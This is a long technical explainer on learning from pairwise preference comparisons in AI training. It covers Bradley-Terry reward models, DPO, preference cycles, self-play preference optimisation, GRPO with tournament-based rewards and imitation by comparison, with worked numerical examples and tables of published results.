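Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the score gives r(a) = τ log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] + τ log Z. The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts two scores. The developer can put τ log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] into the log-loss in place of r(a) and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty remains implicit in the loss, through the reference policy. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the longer procedure at summarising and simple dialogue. But it also assumes that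 one score per answer explains every comparison, so it can't represent cycles either.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that this approach could train deep neural networks with a practical amount of human feedback. They ran three processes at once: the agent trained to raise its predicted reward, people compared pairs of short clips of its behaviour, and the reward model kept learning from all the comparisons so far. A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards at each step. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a careless choice between a very good clip and a very bad one would not distort the scores.

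| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning on most, but no progress past the first level of Qbert |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Learned, with some confusion when the background changed |

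The last three tasks had no programmed reward to compare with, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves. For Atari, they estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained one reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip and another to predict which of two clips had the higher total. On the robotics tasks, training on comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied widely in scale, which made the totals hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

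Collecting all the comparisons at the start worked badly. In Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played very long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips.

The robotics and Atari tests provide little evidence about cycles. Each task has a true reward, so there was a consistent order for the reward model to learn, and inconsistent answers were mostly human error.

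### What the fit does to a cycle

At the best fit, the upward and downward pushes on each score cancel out. Munos and colleagues prove that each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the opponents in the data, then equals its actual win rate. If the data contain every pair equally often, this is enough to work out the scores for the ten judges.

A beats B 80% of the time and C 40% of the time, so its two win rates add up to 1.2. C's add up to 1 and B's to 0.8. Since C is exactly in the middle, we can set its score to 0, A's to s and B's to −s. A's predicted win rates must add up to 1.2, so

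σ(s) + σ(2s) = 1.2,

which gives s ≈ 0.27.

| Comparison | Judges | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 63% |
| B over C | 60% | 43% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The model gets the average win rates right but predicts the wrong winner for two of the three pairs. The ranking A, B, C would get only one pair wrong, but the fit gives A, C, B because it matches average win rates and doesn't maximize the number of correctly predicted winners.

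Without a KL penalty, the trained policy always gives A, which loses to C 60% of the time. With a penalty and a reference policy that gives all three answers equally often, the trained policy gives A 43% of the time when τ is 1 and 93% when τ is 0.1. But no value of τ produces the equilibrium, which gives C three times as often as A, because A's higher score always makes the trained policy give A more often than C.

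Swamy and colleagues use a different table to prove that both standard RLHF and DPO can miss the equilibrium. Their proof for RLHF mistakenly takes the fitted scores of the three options to be 0, 1 and 0, when the log-loss gives about −0.42, 0.42 and 0. The conclusion still holds, because the equilibrium gives the first option more often than the third, while the corrected scores rank the third higher.

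With balanced data, then, the fit ranks answers by average win rate, which is the Borda rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning follows this rule when it pools people whose differences the data don't record. The fit can therefore fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, even when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five judges rank three answers x, y, z and the other three rank them z, x, y. Most judges prefer z to each of the others, but reward training picks x, which has a higher average win rate (70% against 60%) because it always beats y.

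*Distributional Preference Learning* also points out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the five-judge example, the three who like z best could pretend to rank x last. The average win rate of x would fall to 40%, and z would win.

### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no scores fit exactly, the log-loss is, apart from a constant, the average KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The fit is therefore a compromise that favours the most common pairs.

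Suppose the ten judges see the pair A–C k times as often as each of the other pairs. To find where the ranking changes, suppose that A and C have equal scores. The model then predicts an even split between them and the same win rate q for each against B. Matching predicted and actual wins gives

- for A: 0.8 + 0.4k = q + 0.5k
- for C: 0.4 + 0.6k = q + 0.5k

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.4 − 0.2k = 0, so k = 2. If the judges see A–C more than twice as often as the other pairs, C scores higher than A. B can also come first if they see A–B less than a third as often as the others.

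| Pairs in the data | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Unpenalised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0 | Always A |
| A–C four times as often as the others | 0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | Always C |
| A–B a tenth as often as the others | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0 | Always B |

The developer can make any of the three answers win by changing the weights, even if no judge changes her mind. This could easily happen by accident. For instance, Christiano and colleagues chose the clips on which several reward models' predictions differed most, which is a sensible way to save effort but also changes the weights.

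Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the preferences exactly, some change in how often each answer appears will change the scores. A preference model, which reads both answers and predicts the winner, avoids this problem in principle because it can learn each pair's win rate separately. With limited data, it will still be less accurate on rare pairs.

The Bradley-Terry model can also fit automatically because of how developers build the pairs. Pukdee and colleagues show that it fits exactly if the winners and losers come from two independent sources, such as when a developer takes every winner from a strong chatbot and every loser from a weak one. An answer's score is then log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and weak chatbots give that answer. Such data contain no cycles, but only because the developer decided the winners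 in advance, so they can't be used to test whether people's own preferences contain cycles.

### A small change in the population

The win rates in the three-group example of Munos and colleagues show why a slight change in the population can flip the reward-based choice. Call the answers X, Y and Z. The first group always prefers Y to X, the second always prefers X to Z, and the third always prefers Z to Y. Each group chooses at random between the other pairs. Let the first group make up 1/3 − ε of the population and each of the others 1/3 + ε/2. Then

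- Y beats X with probability 2/3 − ε/2
- X beats Z with probability 2/3 + ε/4
- Z beats Y with probability 2/3 + ε/4

X's two win rates add up to 1 + 3ε/4, Y's to 1 − 3ε/4 and Z's to 1. So X has the highest score if ε is positive, and Y does if ε is negative.

| | First group 32.3% (ε = 0.01) | First group 34.3% (ε = −0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of X, Y, Z | 0.01, −0.01, 0 | −0.01, 0.01, 0 |
| Unpenalised reward training | Always X | Always Y |
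| Equilibrium (X, Y, Z) | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% |

The jump from X to Y is this sharp only without a KL penalty. With τ at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives all three answers equally often, the probability of X falls from 37% to 30%. But with the same penalty, the ten judges' policy still gave A 93% of the time. A penalty strong enough to keep that policy mixed would also keep the agent close to the reference policy on questions where the judges clearly agree.

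### Reward models and self-play on three options

Swamy and colleagues tested what happens in training when the comparisons form a cycle. They used three options and three groups like those above, and varied the group sizes. They trained one policy by self-play, using its win rate against its own outputs as the reward, and another on a reward model that they refitted after every 16 policy updates. Both policies trained for 50 million steps.

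Averaged over the whole run, the self-play policy's choices matched the equilibrium almost exactly. The policy with the reward model typically ended up giving a single option nearly all the time, even though its bonus for random choices, meant to prevent this, was 100 times as large as the self-play policy's. With a smaller bonus and a reward model that was refitted less often, it settled on an arbitrary option early in the run.

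The reward model did better when the comparisons were noisy. Swamy and colleagues randomly reversed some of the comparisons in simulated control tasks with a true reward. Self-play matched the reward model on some tasks but did noticeably worse on others, although it had generally learned at least as fast when all the comparisons were correct. The reward model probably handled noise better because it averages over thousands of comparisons, so the errors partly cancel, whereas this version of self-play used each noisy result directly. Learning a preference model first might give self-play the same protection, but Swamy and colleagues didn't test that.

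### Why a single score is often good enough

Besides averaging out noise, a score can predict comparisons that nobody has made. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model scored the rest. Scores also take little compute to use in training, since the reward model runs only once on each new answer. To estimate a win rate, the developer has to sample at least two answers to the same question and compare them.

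How much is lost by using a single score depends on how badly it fits the comparisons. Liu and colleagues prove that unpenalised reward training and the equilibrium give the same answer if the Bradley-Terry model holds and there are no ties. The evidence on AI judges suggests that strict cycles are uncommon, but the five-judge example shows that a low cycle rate doesn't guarantee that the two answers match.

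Even when a Bradley-Terry model fits the comparisons perfectly, the policy with the highest average score can lose to another policy more than half the time if something restricts which policies are allowed. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers whose scores are 0, log 9 (about 2.20) and log 2 (about 0.69). Suppose the policy must give the first answer exactly twice as often as the second. The highest possible average score is 0.73, from giving the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Always giving the third answer averages only 0.69, but it beats that mixture 50.5% of the time. This can happen because a very high score raises the average a lot but can't raise a win rate above 100%. A KL penalty can restrict a policy in a similar way, so maximizing the average score and maximizing the win rate may lead to different policies even when people's preferences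 fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

In practice the difference can be small. Munos and colleagues trained language models to summarise text and used a larger model, PaLM 2, to compare the summaries. RLHF summaries won 51.1% of the comparisons with self-play ones, although the best of the other game-based methods beat RLHF about 60% of the time. They caution that the methods relied on different learned models and that they hadn't tuned the settings carefully, so the experiment doesn't show which approach is better.

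### Refitting the score as the policy changes

The failures on cycles are worst when the developer fits the scores once and never updates them. Suppose the policy trained on the ten judges' comparisons now gives A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. Against this policy, A wins 51% of the time, B 23.5% and C 58.5%. Training continues towards A if the developer keeps the old scores. If the developer collects new pairs from the current policy and refits, C gets the highest score and training turns towards C.

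When all the pairs come from the current policy, the opponents in the data are that policy's own answers. Because predicted and actual average win rates match, the new scores rank every answer by its win rate against the current policy, which self-play uses as its reward. The two rewards differ in size but put the answers in the same order. At the equilibrium, A, B and C each win 50% of the time, so a refitted reward model gives them equal scores and no longer pushes the policy towards A.

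The resemblance weakens if the developer keeps old comparisons in the data, as Christiano and colleagues did. An answer the agent gave mostly early in training then gets a score based mainly on early opponents, even if it would do much better or worse against the current policy.

Frequent refitting also has drawbacks. It needs a steady supply of new comparisons, and the reward changes while the policy is still adapting to it. In the experiment with three options, Swamy and colleagues refitted more often than every 16 updates, expecting the policy to come closer to the equilibrium, but training became unstable. In their control tasks, however, freezing the reward model partway through consistently made the results worse, even though a single true reward existed.

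## Training directly on win rates

If a developer keeps refitting a reward model to fresh comparisons, the model's scores end up ranking answers by their win rate against the current policy. The developer can also estimate that win rate directly by sampling a few answers and comparing them, then use it as the reward without fitting any scores.

### The one-sided gradient

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano proposes drawing two outputs, a and b, independently from the same policy and following the gradient of the expected comparison E[C(a, b)] with respect to the first output only. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises a quantity fastest.

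The restriction to the first output is essential. Both outputs come from the same policy, so any pair is as likely to come up in one order as in the other, and because C(a, b) = −C(b, a), the two orders cancel. E[C(a, b)] is therefore 0 for every policy, good or bad, and its full gradient is 0 too. Improving the policy improves both players equally. To get a signal, the developer has to hold the opponent fixed and measure how a slightly changed policy would do against the unchanged one. The update is then the average of

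C(a, b) · ∇ log π(a),

where ∇ log π(a) is the direction that makes a more likely. If a beats b, a becomes more likely, and if it loses, less likely. The same comparison can be used again with the roles swapped, so that the winner goes up and the loser goes down.

Suppose a policy gives each of the three answers the ten judges compared equally often. Against this policy, A's average reward is 0.133, B's is −0.133 and C's is 0, so training moves probability from B to A. Once the policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, A and C both average 0.06 and B averages −0.24. C's average has risen to match A's because C is now compared with A more often. The policy's own average is still 0.5 × 0.06 − 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.06 = 0, so average reward in self-play is a poor measure of progress.

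One comparison per output gives a noisy estimate. A developer can instead sample a group of outputs and reward each one with its average result in comparisons with the others. Yu (2026) proves in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* that the expected update is then the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the policy, which is Christiano's rule.

Christiano also gives an evolutionary version, which needs no gradient. The developer keeps a population of candidates, and each candidate's fitness is its average result when compared with the current population. If the comparisons follow a single order, fitness depends only on rank. In a population of five, comparing each candidate with the other four gives fitnesses of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. Yu notes that evolution strategies, an established family of optimisation methods, already used centred ranks like these.

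### Self-play preference optimisation

Swamy and colleagues developed the idea into an algorithm called self-play preference optimisation (SPO), for agents that take many steps in each attempt. Its practical version works as follows:

1. Fill a queue with trajectories from the starting policy, typically 10 to 100 of them.
2. Sample a new trajectory from the current policy.
3. Compare it with every trajectory in the queue, and use the average comparison as its reward.
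4. Divide the reward equally among the steps of the trajectory.
5. Update the policy with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
6. Add the new trajectory to the queue, drop the oldest, and return to step 2.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the equal division in step 4 doesn't change which policies are best for a given reward. The queue works only if the agent attempts the same task every time, so it doesn't suit a chatbot, which gets different questions.

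Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which takes twice the memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues show that the second policy is redundant. If both policies start identical, they receive the same rewards by antisymmetry, so the same algorithm updates them in the same way and they stay identical. One policy playing itself therefore has the same guarantee as two, but this covers the average of all the policies produced during training, not the final one.

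One of their experiments shows that difference. A simulated four-legged robot moved around on a plane, and the comparisons depended on where it finished. An attempt lost to any that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it around the centre, and within a slice it was better to end farther out. No direction is best, so the equilibrium should spread the end points evenly around the centre. During training, the robot's end points swept out full circles with a radius of about 10. Its behaviour was close to the equilibrium on average, but at any given time it favoured one direction.

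In another task, the robot had to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the reward from the last quarter of the attempt under a cap. An agent that earns at a steady rate can collect at most four times the cap. SPO consistently exceeded that figure by earning quickly and then slowing down, while agents trained with a reward model often failed to reach it. The reward model scored each step from the current situation and action alone, so it couldn't represent a rule that applies only near the end.

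### How well it works in control tasks

Yu compared SPO with three other ways of learning from comparisons, using ten training runs for each result. Yu's method compares two trajectories at many points in time, each time by which one did better from that point on, so an action gets credit only for what followed it. A second version subtracts a learned baseline, which predicts from the two situations alone which trajectory will do better. The last column shows a reward model trained on the same comparisons as Yu's method. Higher numbers are better.

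| Task | SPO | Comparing from each step | With learned baseline | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 1310 | 1481 | 2196 | 2371 |
| Hopping (Hopper) | 2564 | 1881 | 2114 | 1827 |
| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 102 | 262 | 258 | 205 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot) | −126 | −128 | −86 | −208 |

No method did best on every task, and many of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. SPO's poor result on LunarLander probably comes from dividing the reward equally, since a few late decisions can determine whether the craft lands or crashes. The reward model did worst where it fitted the comparisons badly. It matched about 70% of them on LunarLander and at least 99% on the running and hopping tasks. On the running task, a standard algorithm trained on the true reward scored 4488, far higher than any method trained only on comparisons.

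These experiments are also relevant to the noise problem that Swamy and colleagues found when they reversed comparisons at random. Randomly reversing a quarter of the comparisons on LunarLander cut the score of Yu's basic method from 262 to 70, but the score was still 258 when the same share of errors fell mostly on near ties. With the learned baseline, the score was 259 even with the random errors. Self-play can therefore resist some noise without a reward model, although these results come from one task.

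Win rates also don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. In an example from Yu, one action always yields 0, and the other yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The second action averages −1.1 but wins 90% of the comparisons, so training on win rates shifts the agent towards it. Developers therefore can't rely on comparisons of single outcomes to prevent rare disasters.

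Nearly all of these comparisons came from a known reward, so they don't test learning on tasks where nobody can write one down. In a small pilot, Yu added a requirement missing from the standard LunarLander reward, that the lander finish on the left half of the landing pad, and had the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite compare written descriptions of the flights. In the first attempt, the agents from every training run crashed on every flight. The descriptions left out speed and leg contact, so the model couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact. With better descriptions, 99% of the flights that didn't crash ended on the left, against 52% for an agent trained on the standard reward. But only 27% of all flights landed, compared with 92% when the comparisons were perfect. Early in training the agent nearly always crashes, and the model judged pairs of similar crashes correctly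 only 53% of the time.

### Choosing the opponent

Christiano compares the policy with itself, but the second output could come from anywhere. Suppose the developer picks one fixed opponent and trains the policy to beat it. For the ten judges' answers, the result depends entirely on the choice:

| Fixed opponent | What training finds | Its win rate | What beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always C | 60% | B |
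| Always B | Always A | 80% | C |
| Always C | Always B | 60% | A |
| All three equally often | Always A | 57% | C |

Training against a fixed opponent produces a policy that beats that opponent, even if it would lose badly to others. Using the equilibrium as the fixed opponent wouldn't help, because every answer wins exactly half the time against it. The policy would get no training signal and could stay at "always B", which loses to A 80% of the time. Self-play avoids this because the opponent changes whenever the policy does.

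*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that the choice of fixed opponent doesn't affect the target if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because one policy then has the highest win rate against every opponent. Otherwise, different opponents generally lead to different policies. In the paper's experiments, though, optimisation success predicted the results better than choices that changed the target.

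Between self-play and a fixed opponent there are mixtures. Munos and colleagues use an opponent that gives answer a with probability proportional to

π(a)^(1−β) · π_ref(a)^β,

where β runs from 0 (self-play) to 1 (always the reference policy). If the current policy gives A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, the reference policy gives all three equally often, and β is 0.5, then the opponent gives A 68% of the time and B and C 16% each. Answers that the policy has almost abandoned stay in play. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* presents β as a trade-off, since *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) expects the equilibrium to depend less on the original data but sees a possible benefit in sampling opponents close to it.

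In their summarising experiment, Munos and colleagues tried these opponents and also a moving average of the policy's own past parameters.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the self-play summariser | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (β = 0) | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Mixture, β = 0.125 | 59.2% | 98.2% |
| Mixture, β = 0.25 | 50.4% | 98.9% |
| Mixture, β = 0.375 | 54.5% | 98.7% |
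| Mixture, β = 0.5 | 49.9% | 98.5% |
| Mixture, β = 0.75 | 31.0% | 96.5% |
| Starting policy only (β = 1) | 21.1% | 94.3% |
| Moving average of past policies (faster) | 44.5% | 97.0% |
| Moving average of past policies (slower) | 36.2% | 96.1% |

The policy trained only against the starting policy beat the starting policy less often than the self-play policy did, even though it was trained to do exactly that. A likely reason is that once nearly every summary beats the starting policy, the rewards are all close to 1 and barely separate better summaries from worse ones. Munos and colleagues conclude that values of β from 0.125 to 0.375 consistently do better than self-play, but the table supports that only for 0.125 and, less clearly, 0.375. The results rise and fall as β increases, which suggests that part of the difference is luck.

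A cheaper option is to train in rounds, with the policy from the last round as the opponent. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used this to bring self-play to language models. In each round the model answers a batch of questions, a preference model estimates each answer's win rate against the others, and training moves the policy towards

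π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) · e^(η · P(a beats π_old)),

where η sets the size of the step. An answer that wins half the time keeps roughly the same probability. Starting from equal probabilities for the ten judges' answers, one round with η = 3 gives A 40%, B 27% and C 33%. With 60,000 questions and a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters, they raised the AlpacaEval win rate of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model against GPT-4-Turbo by over 11 points, to 28.5%, after a correction for answer length.

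### Why scores bunch together

Many developers now train language-model agents with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, the model produces a group of outputs and a judge scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each output's score and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes outputs that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. As *IRPM* (2026) explains, the group average serves as the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need a separate network to predict the expected reward.

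The weakness appears when the outputs become similar in quality. Suppose a judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. Early in training, when the true quality of a group's outputs has a standard deviation of 0.2, errors account for about 2% of the variance in the scores. They account for half when the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.03, and for 90% when it falls to 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores rescales them to the same range each time, so the updates stay just as large while noise makes up more of them.

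Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, report this problem in agents that plan trips and write research reports. The judge's scores for a group of outputs fell in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and varied about as much when it rescored the same output as they did between outputs. Scores also bunched together when Yu asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to rate 2,046 flight descriptions from 0 to 10. It gave 731 of them a 9 and 274 a 0, and half the pairs were tied. The scores ordered the pairs correctly 55% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 66% for direct comparisons.

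However, Yu's results also suggest that comparisons can recover differences hidden by a coarse scale only if the judge can see them. Comparing was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring for clear differences, but every method was close to chance for near ties. As a group's outputs converge, more of the pairs have differences that the judge can't see.

Replacing the scores with comparisons requires little change to GRPO. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses each output's average win rate against the rest of its group as the reward, but notes that this takes more compute, especially when the judge reasons before answering. *GOPO* (2026) keeps a reward model but uses only the rank of each score within the group. In a test with a small Qwen model, this led to higher average rewards than ordinary GRPO throughout training. Ranking takes little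 compute and removes the dependence on the size of the scores, but the ranks still follow the reward model's single order.

### Tournaments

Comparing every pair in a group takes a lot of computation, particularly when the outputs are an agent's long trajectories. Zhang and colleagues, mainly at Alibaba, tried five ways of turning comparisons into a ranking. They used each one to train an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on travel planning, then measured how often its plans beat reference plans from strong commercial models. Before reinforcement learning, the model's plans won 16.4% of the time.

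| Design | Procedure | Comparisons for 8 outputs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Every output meets one reference output | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | Outputs with equal records meet, for three rounds | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Random draw; two losses eliminate an output | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | Anchor results set the draw; one loss eliminates an output | 14 | 32.5% |
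| All pairs | Every output meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |

The anchor is the output the model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. Comparing each output with the anchor shows roughly how good it is, but two outputs that both beat the anchor easily are hard to tell apart. The seeded knockout uses these results to keep the outputs that look best from meeting, and eliminating each other, in the early rounds. This design scored within half a point of comparing all pairs while using half as many comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues chose it for their main experiments. They turn the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0, and have the judge compare every pair in both orders.

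| Task | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO with scores | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes with several stops | 10.6% | 11.0% | 32.1% |
| Finding nearby places | 29.7% | 26.3% | 66.1% |
| Comparing means of transport | 14.1% | 14.3% | 31.7% |
| One-day trips | 20.4% | 21.9% | 58.0% |
| Trips of several days | 7.1% | 8.6% | 21.0% |
| Research reports | 16.7% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Writing (average score out of 100) | 72.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |

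The improvement is large, but some of it may come from extra information, because ArenaRL's judge read the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer, whereas the judge for the scoring methods read only the answer. For research reports, the win rates count only valid answers, which the GRPO agent produced in 17% of cases and the ArenaRL agent in 99%. GRPO's win rate is therefore based on very few reports, and the difference in valid answers is arguably the more important result. The writing benchmarks are useful evidence because they score each text separately, so they don't automatically favour a model trained on comparisons.

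*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer comparison of reward designs, using the same policy, judge and training data for each. The agent searches the web and writes 8 long reports per question, which enter a knockout tournament with a random draw. A report earns a point for each round it wins, and the tournament can run several times with new draws before the points become rewards.

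| Reward | Judge calls per question | Score after first pass through the data | Score after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 tournaments | 56 | 47.0 | 53.8 |

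Relative rewards clearly did better than the average scoring method. But the best of the five scoring methods, which normalises each criterion separately before adding them, reached 50.7 after the second pass, slightly more than comparing all pairs. So how a developer combines scores can matter as much as whether they use scores or comparisons.

Running three tournaments was the best choice after the first pass and the worst after the second, even though repeating the tournament should make the ranking steadily more accurate. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation, because each result comes from a single training run, which took about 1,700 to 3,600 GPU-hours on high-end chips. Zhang and Ranganath recommend running this kind of training with several random seeds for that reason. The judge that supplied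 the rewards also graded the final reports, so some of the gain could come from better adaptation to that judge.

Two tournaments beat the full set of pairs after both passes, which is also odd, because they used half the judge calls and are very unlikely to have measured the ranking better. One possible explanation is that a knockout gives more of the reward to the best output. With a perfect judge and a random draw, the best of 8 reports earns 3 points and the second best earns 1.4 on average, while their win rates over all pairs would be 100% and 86%.

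### What a knockout does to a cycle

A knockout eliminates an output after one loss on the assumption that whatever beat it would also beat everything it could beat. That is true only if the outputs have an order. Take the ten judges' answers, decide each match by majority vote, and add a fourth answer D that loses to all the others:

| First round | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats D, B beats C | A beats B | A |
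| B beats D, C beats A | B beats C | B |
| C beats D, A beats B | C beats A | C |

Whichever of A, B and C meets D first wins the knockout tournament, even though none of the three is best. Comparing all pairs would correctly reward them equally, because each would have two wins.

The damage depends on how the draw is made. With random draws, as in Yang and colleagues' method, A, B and C each win a third of the time, so the error is noise that repeated tournaments average out. Seeding can make the error systematic. If the anchor is close to A, C gets the best seed because it beats A, so it is likely to meet D first and go on to win the tournament. Training would then keep rewarding C over B because of the anchor, although most judges prefer B to C. Strict cycles seem to be uncommon among AI judges, so a knockout is often a reasonable way to save comparisons. To check whether cycles are uncommon,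 a developer could compare all pairs for a small sample of questions, since the knockout results can't show this.

### Imitation by comparison

The same approach works when the goal is to copy human behaviour. In adversarial imitation, a classifier network learns to tell human behaviour from the agent's, and the agent learns to behave in ways the classifier labels as human. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the standard version, in which the classifier judges one action at a time and the agent's reward depends on the classifier's confidence that a human took that action.

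Christiano suggested showing the classifier two trajectories, one from a human and one from the agent, and training it to pick the human's. The developer can then use the classifier to compare the agent's own attempts during training. As with human feedback, he expected the biggest advantage early in training, when two poor attempts can still differ in how human they look. He also noted that the change makes no difference for a simple linear classifier, as in a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, because comparing two behaviours then just means subtracting their scores.

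*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models that reason before answering. One model acts as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question, and the critic sees that answer next to an expert's and either picks the expert's or calls a tie. The critic earns 1 for a correct choice and a smaller reward for a tie. If a tie is worth 0.55, the critic should call one whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy earns 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a partial reward when the critic calls a tie.

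Their reason for comparing answers is almost the opposite of Christiano's. They were concerned about the end of training, when the policy's answers are nearly as good as the expert's. A critic that judges one answer at a time can't reliably tell them apart at that point, so its rewards become random. Letting the critic compare the policy's answer with the expert's, and call a tie, keeps the rewards steady. Early in training, their method has the weakness that Christiano wanted to avoid. Bad answers nearly always lose to the expert's, so the rewards barely distinguish between them. Comparing two of the policy's own answers, as he proposed, would still show which is better.

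| Task and model size | Imitating the expert answers directly | Best other method without a checker | Pairwise critic | Training with an answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers (1.5 billion) | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems (7 billion) | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, win rate against the expert's (7 billion) | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | None exists |

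To isolate the effect of comparing, Cai and colleagues replaced the pairwise critic with one that judged single answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mathematics problems then fell from 41.3% to 36.9%. Keeping the pairwise critic but removing the tie option lowered accuracy to 38.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the first drop is suggestive and the second could be chance. The critic also raised accuracy after training, to 53.6%, when the same model wrote 16 answers to each problem and the critic picked one through a knockout.

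Scoring outputs individually is still an alternative to comparing them in pairs. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a classifier to separate expert responses from the model's own, using features chosen by the developer, and rewards each response according to how expert-like it looks. This gives an explicit score that can rank any number of candidates.

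## Getting the training to settle

Christiano expected self-play to end at the minimax equilibrium if it converges. If one answer beats all the others, self-play moves steadily towards it. But if the best answers form a cycle, the simplest kind of self-play circles the equilibrium or spirals away from it, and the developer has to change the algorithm to make it converge.

### When one answer beats all the others

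The simplest kind of self-play is the multiplicative update, which Wu and colleagues approximated for language models. Each step changes the policy π to

π_new(a) = π(a) · e^(η · C(a, π)) / Z,

where C(a, π) is the average result of a against the policy's own answers, η is the step size and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an answer w beats every other answer by a margin of at least m. With very small steps, log π(w) grows at the rate C(w, π), which is at least m · [1 − π(w)] and so stays positive until the policy always gives w. Larger steps also work if η is small compared with m. The other answers can be in any order or form a cycle among themselves.

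Progress can be slow, though. In the earlier example, x beats both y and z 51% of the time, and y beats z 90% of the time. Training first favours y because it does well against z. Once z has almost disappeared, x gains on y, but only by 0.02 in log-odds per step when η is 1, so going from an even split between x and y to 99% x takes about 230 steps. Swamy and colleagues prove that self-play converges faster when a true reward underlies the comparisons, at a rate that matches standard methods.

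### When the best answers form a cycle

To see what a cycle does, measure how far the policy is from the equilibrium p* by the KL divergence KL(p* ‖ π), which is the sum of p*(a) · log[p*(a)/π(a)] over all answers. Substituting the update gives

KL(p* ‖ π_new) = KL(p* ‖ π) − η · C(p*, π) + log Z.

For the ten judges, each of the three answers ties with the equilibrium, so every policy does too, and C(p*, π) is 0. The divergence therefore changes by log Z at each step.

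Z is the average of e^(η · C(a, π)) over the policy's answers. The average of C(a, π) is 0, because a policy ties with itself. Since the exponential curves upwards, the average of the exponentials is greater than e⁰ = 1 unless every C(a, π) is 0, which happens only at the equilibrium. So log Z is positive everywhere else, and every step takes the policy further from the equilibrium.

Here is the first step from equal probabilities, with η = 1:

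| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Average result against the policy | 0.133 | −0.133 | 0 |
| Multiplier | 1.143 | 0.875 | 1 |
| New probability | 0.379 | 0.290 | 0.331 |
| Equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

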